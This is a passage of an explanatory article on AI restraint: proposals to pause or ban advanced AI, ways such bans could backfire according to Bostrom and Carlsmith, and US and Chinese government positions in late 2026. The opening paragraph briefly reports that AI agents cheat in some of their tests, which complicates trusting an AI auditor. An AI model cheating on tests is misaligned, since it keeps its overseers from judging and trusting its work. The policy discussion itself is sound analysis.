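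The AI Futures Project points out that inspectors could have an AI auditor report only whether a company had followed the rules, then wipe its memory so that it couldn't reveal how the company's model worked. Both countries would have to trust the auditor, which would be hard while AI agents cheat in some of their tests.

### How restraint could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve slowing the wrong people or the wrong kind of research.

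A ban on unsafe AI could move work to secret projects, careless developers or countries that refuse to cooperate, as in the rivalry version of the argument, but it wouldn't necessarily increase the total risk. Suppose that in the two-clock model, unsafe AI has a 40% chance of coming first and a 45% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, while safe AI poses no risk. The total risk is then 18%. A ban cuts the rate of unsafe AI by four-fifths, but the remaining work is secret and twice as likely to end in catastrophe. If safety research continues at its old speed, the total risk falls to 11%. If the ban slows safe AI by four-fifths as well, the total risk rises to 36%. In this example, protecting safety research matters more than stopping every secret project.

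A ban could also exempt national security. AI development might then move from companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. A small group with a powerful military AI might also find it easier to seize control of a government. Bostrom suggests preventing this with an international agreement that covers all new frontier systems and includes effective inspections. That would be a good solution in principle, but armed forces rarely welcome foreign inspectors, and a government may refuse to sign without an exemption.

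Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Countries might put all AI development into one international project, or one country might become strong enough to impose restraint on the others. Either could prevent an unsafe superintelligence but leave whoever ran the system in control of the world. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their work public and giving their powers an expiry date. Racing can also concentrate power if one company or country gets far ahead, and a slower pace would give people more time to protect democratic institutions. Carlsmith is therefore unsure whether the strictest forms of restraint would make dangerous concentrations of power more or less likely.

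He also thinks some supporters of restraint are too quick to dismiss the danger of authoritarian countries catching up. An agreement could in principle hold every country at its current level of AI, but in practice the leader might lose some of its advantage. Permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe if it drastically limited humanity's future. Better protection against theft would help, because countries that can't copy American models would gain less from an American slowdown.

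A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. It could happen even if everyone acted rationally. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, each new group of leaders may have its own reasons for delay. He thinks this is more likely when one powerful body controls AI everywhere than when developers compete.

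An expiry date would keep a ban from becoming permanent, but it might allow a launch before anyone had made AI safe. Requiring AI to meet a safety standard first could make the ban permanent, because developers might never meet the standard. A sensible compromise is a ban that expires unless governments renew it, with a requirement that they compare the remaining AI risk with the harm from waiting. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, keeping a ban for 20 years too long would add about two percentage points of existential risk. That is serious, but ending the ban too early would be worse if AI still carried a 20% risk.

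Badly designed rules could also produce what Bostrom calls "safety theater", in which companies spend their time on paperwork while the real danger stays the same. Testing rules before a crisis is probably the best defence, since it would show which rules companies could evade and which got in the way of safety research.

He also considers a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous AI was about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. There would be less risk of a permanent ban or a world government than with a global prohibition, but the delay would also be shorter.

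### Where governments stand

By late 2026, governments were discussing restraint but had not adopted anything like these proposals. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

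The wording about precursors matters for safety research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would reach AI already in use. If that is right, safety researchers could lose access to some of the systems they most need to study. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be closer to the AI Futures Project's third option, although the project would let companies use older models.

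President Trump has wavered on AI regulation. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

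Some state lawmakers want companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state AI safety laws urged frontier laboratories to pace development together, writing that coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. One of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter pointed out that an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, so companies may still need the federal government's help.

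After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). IFP wants the two countries to use the dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to check that each side follows them.

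Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A rule about military decisions wouldn't slow the development of superintelligence, even if both countries followed it.
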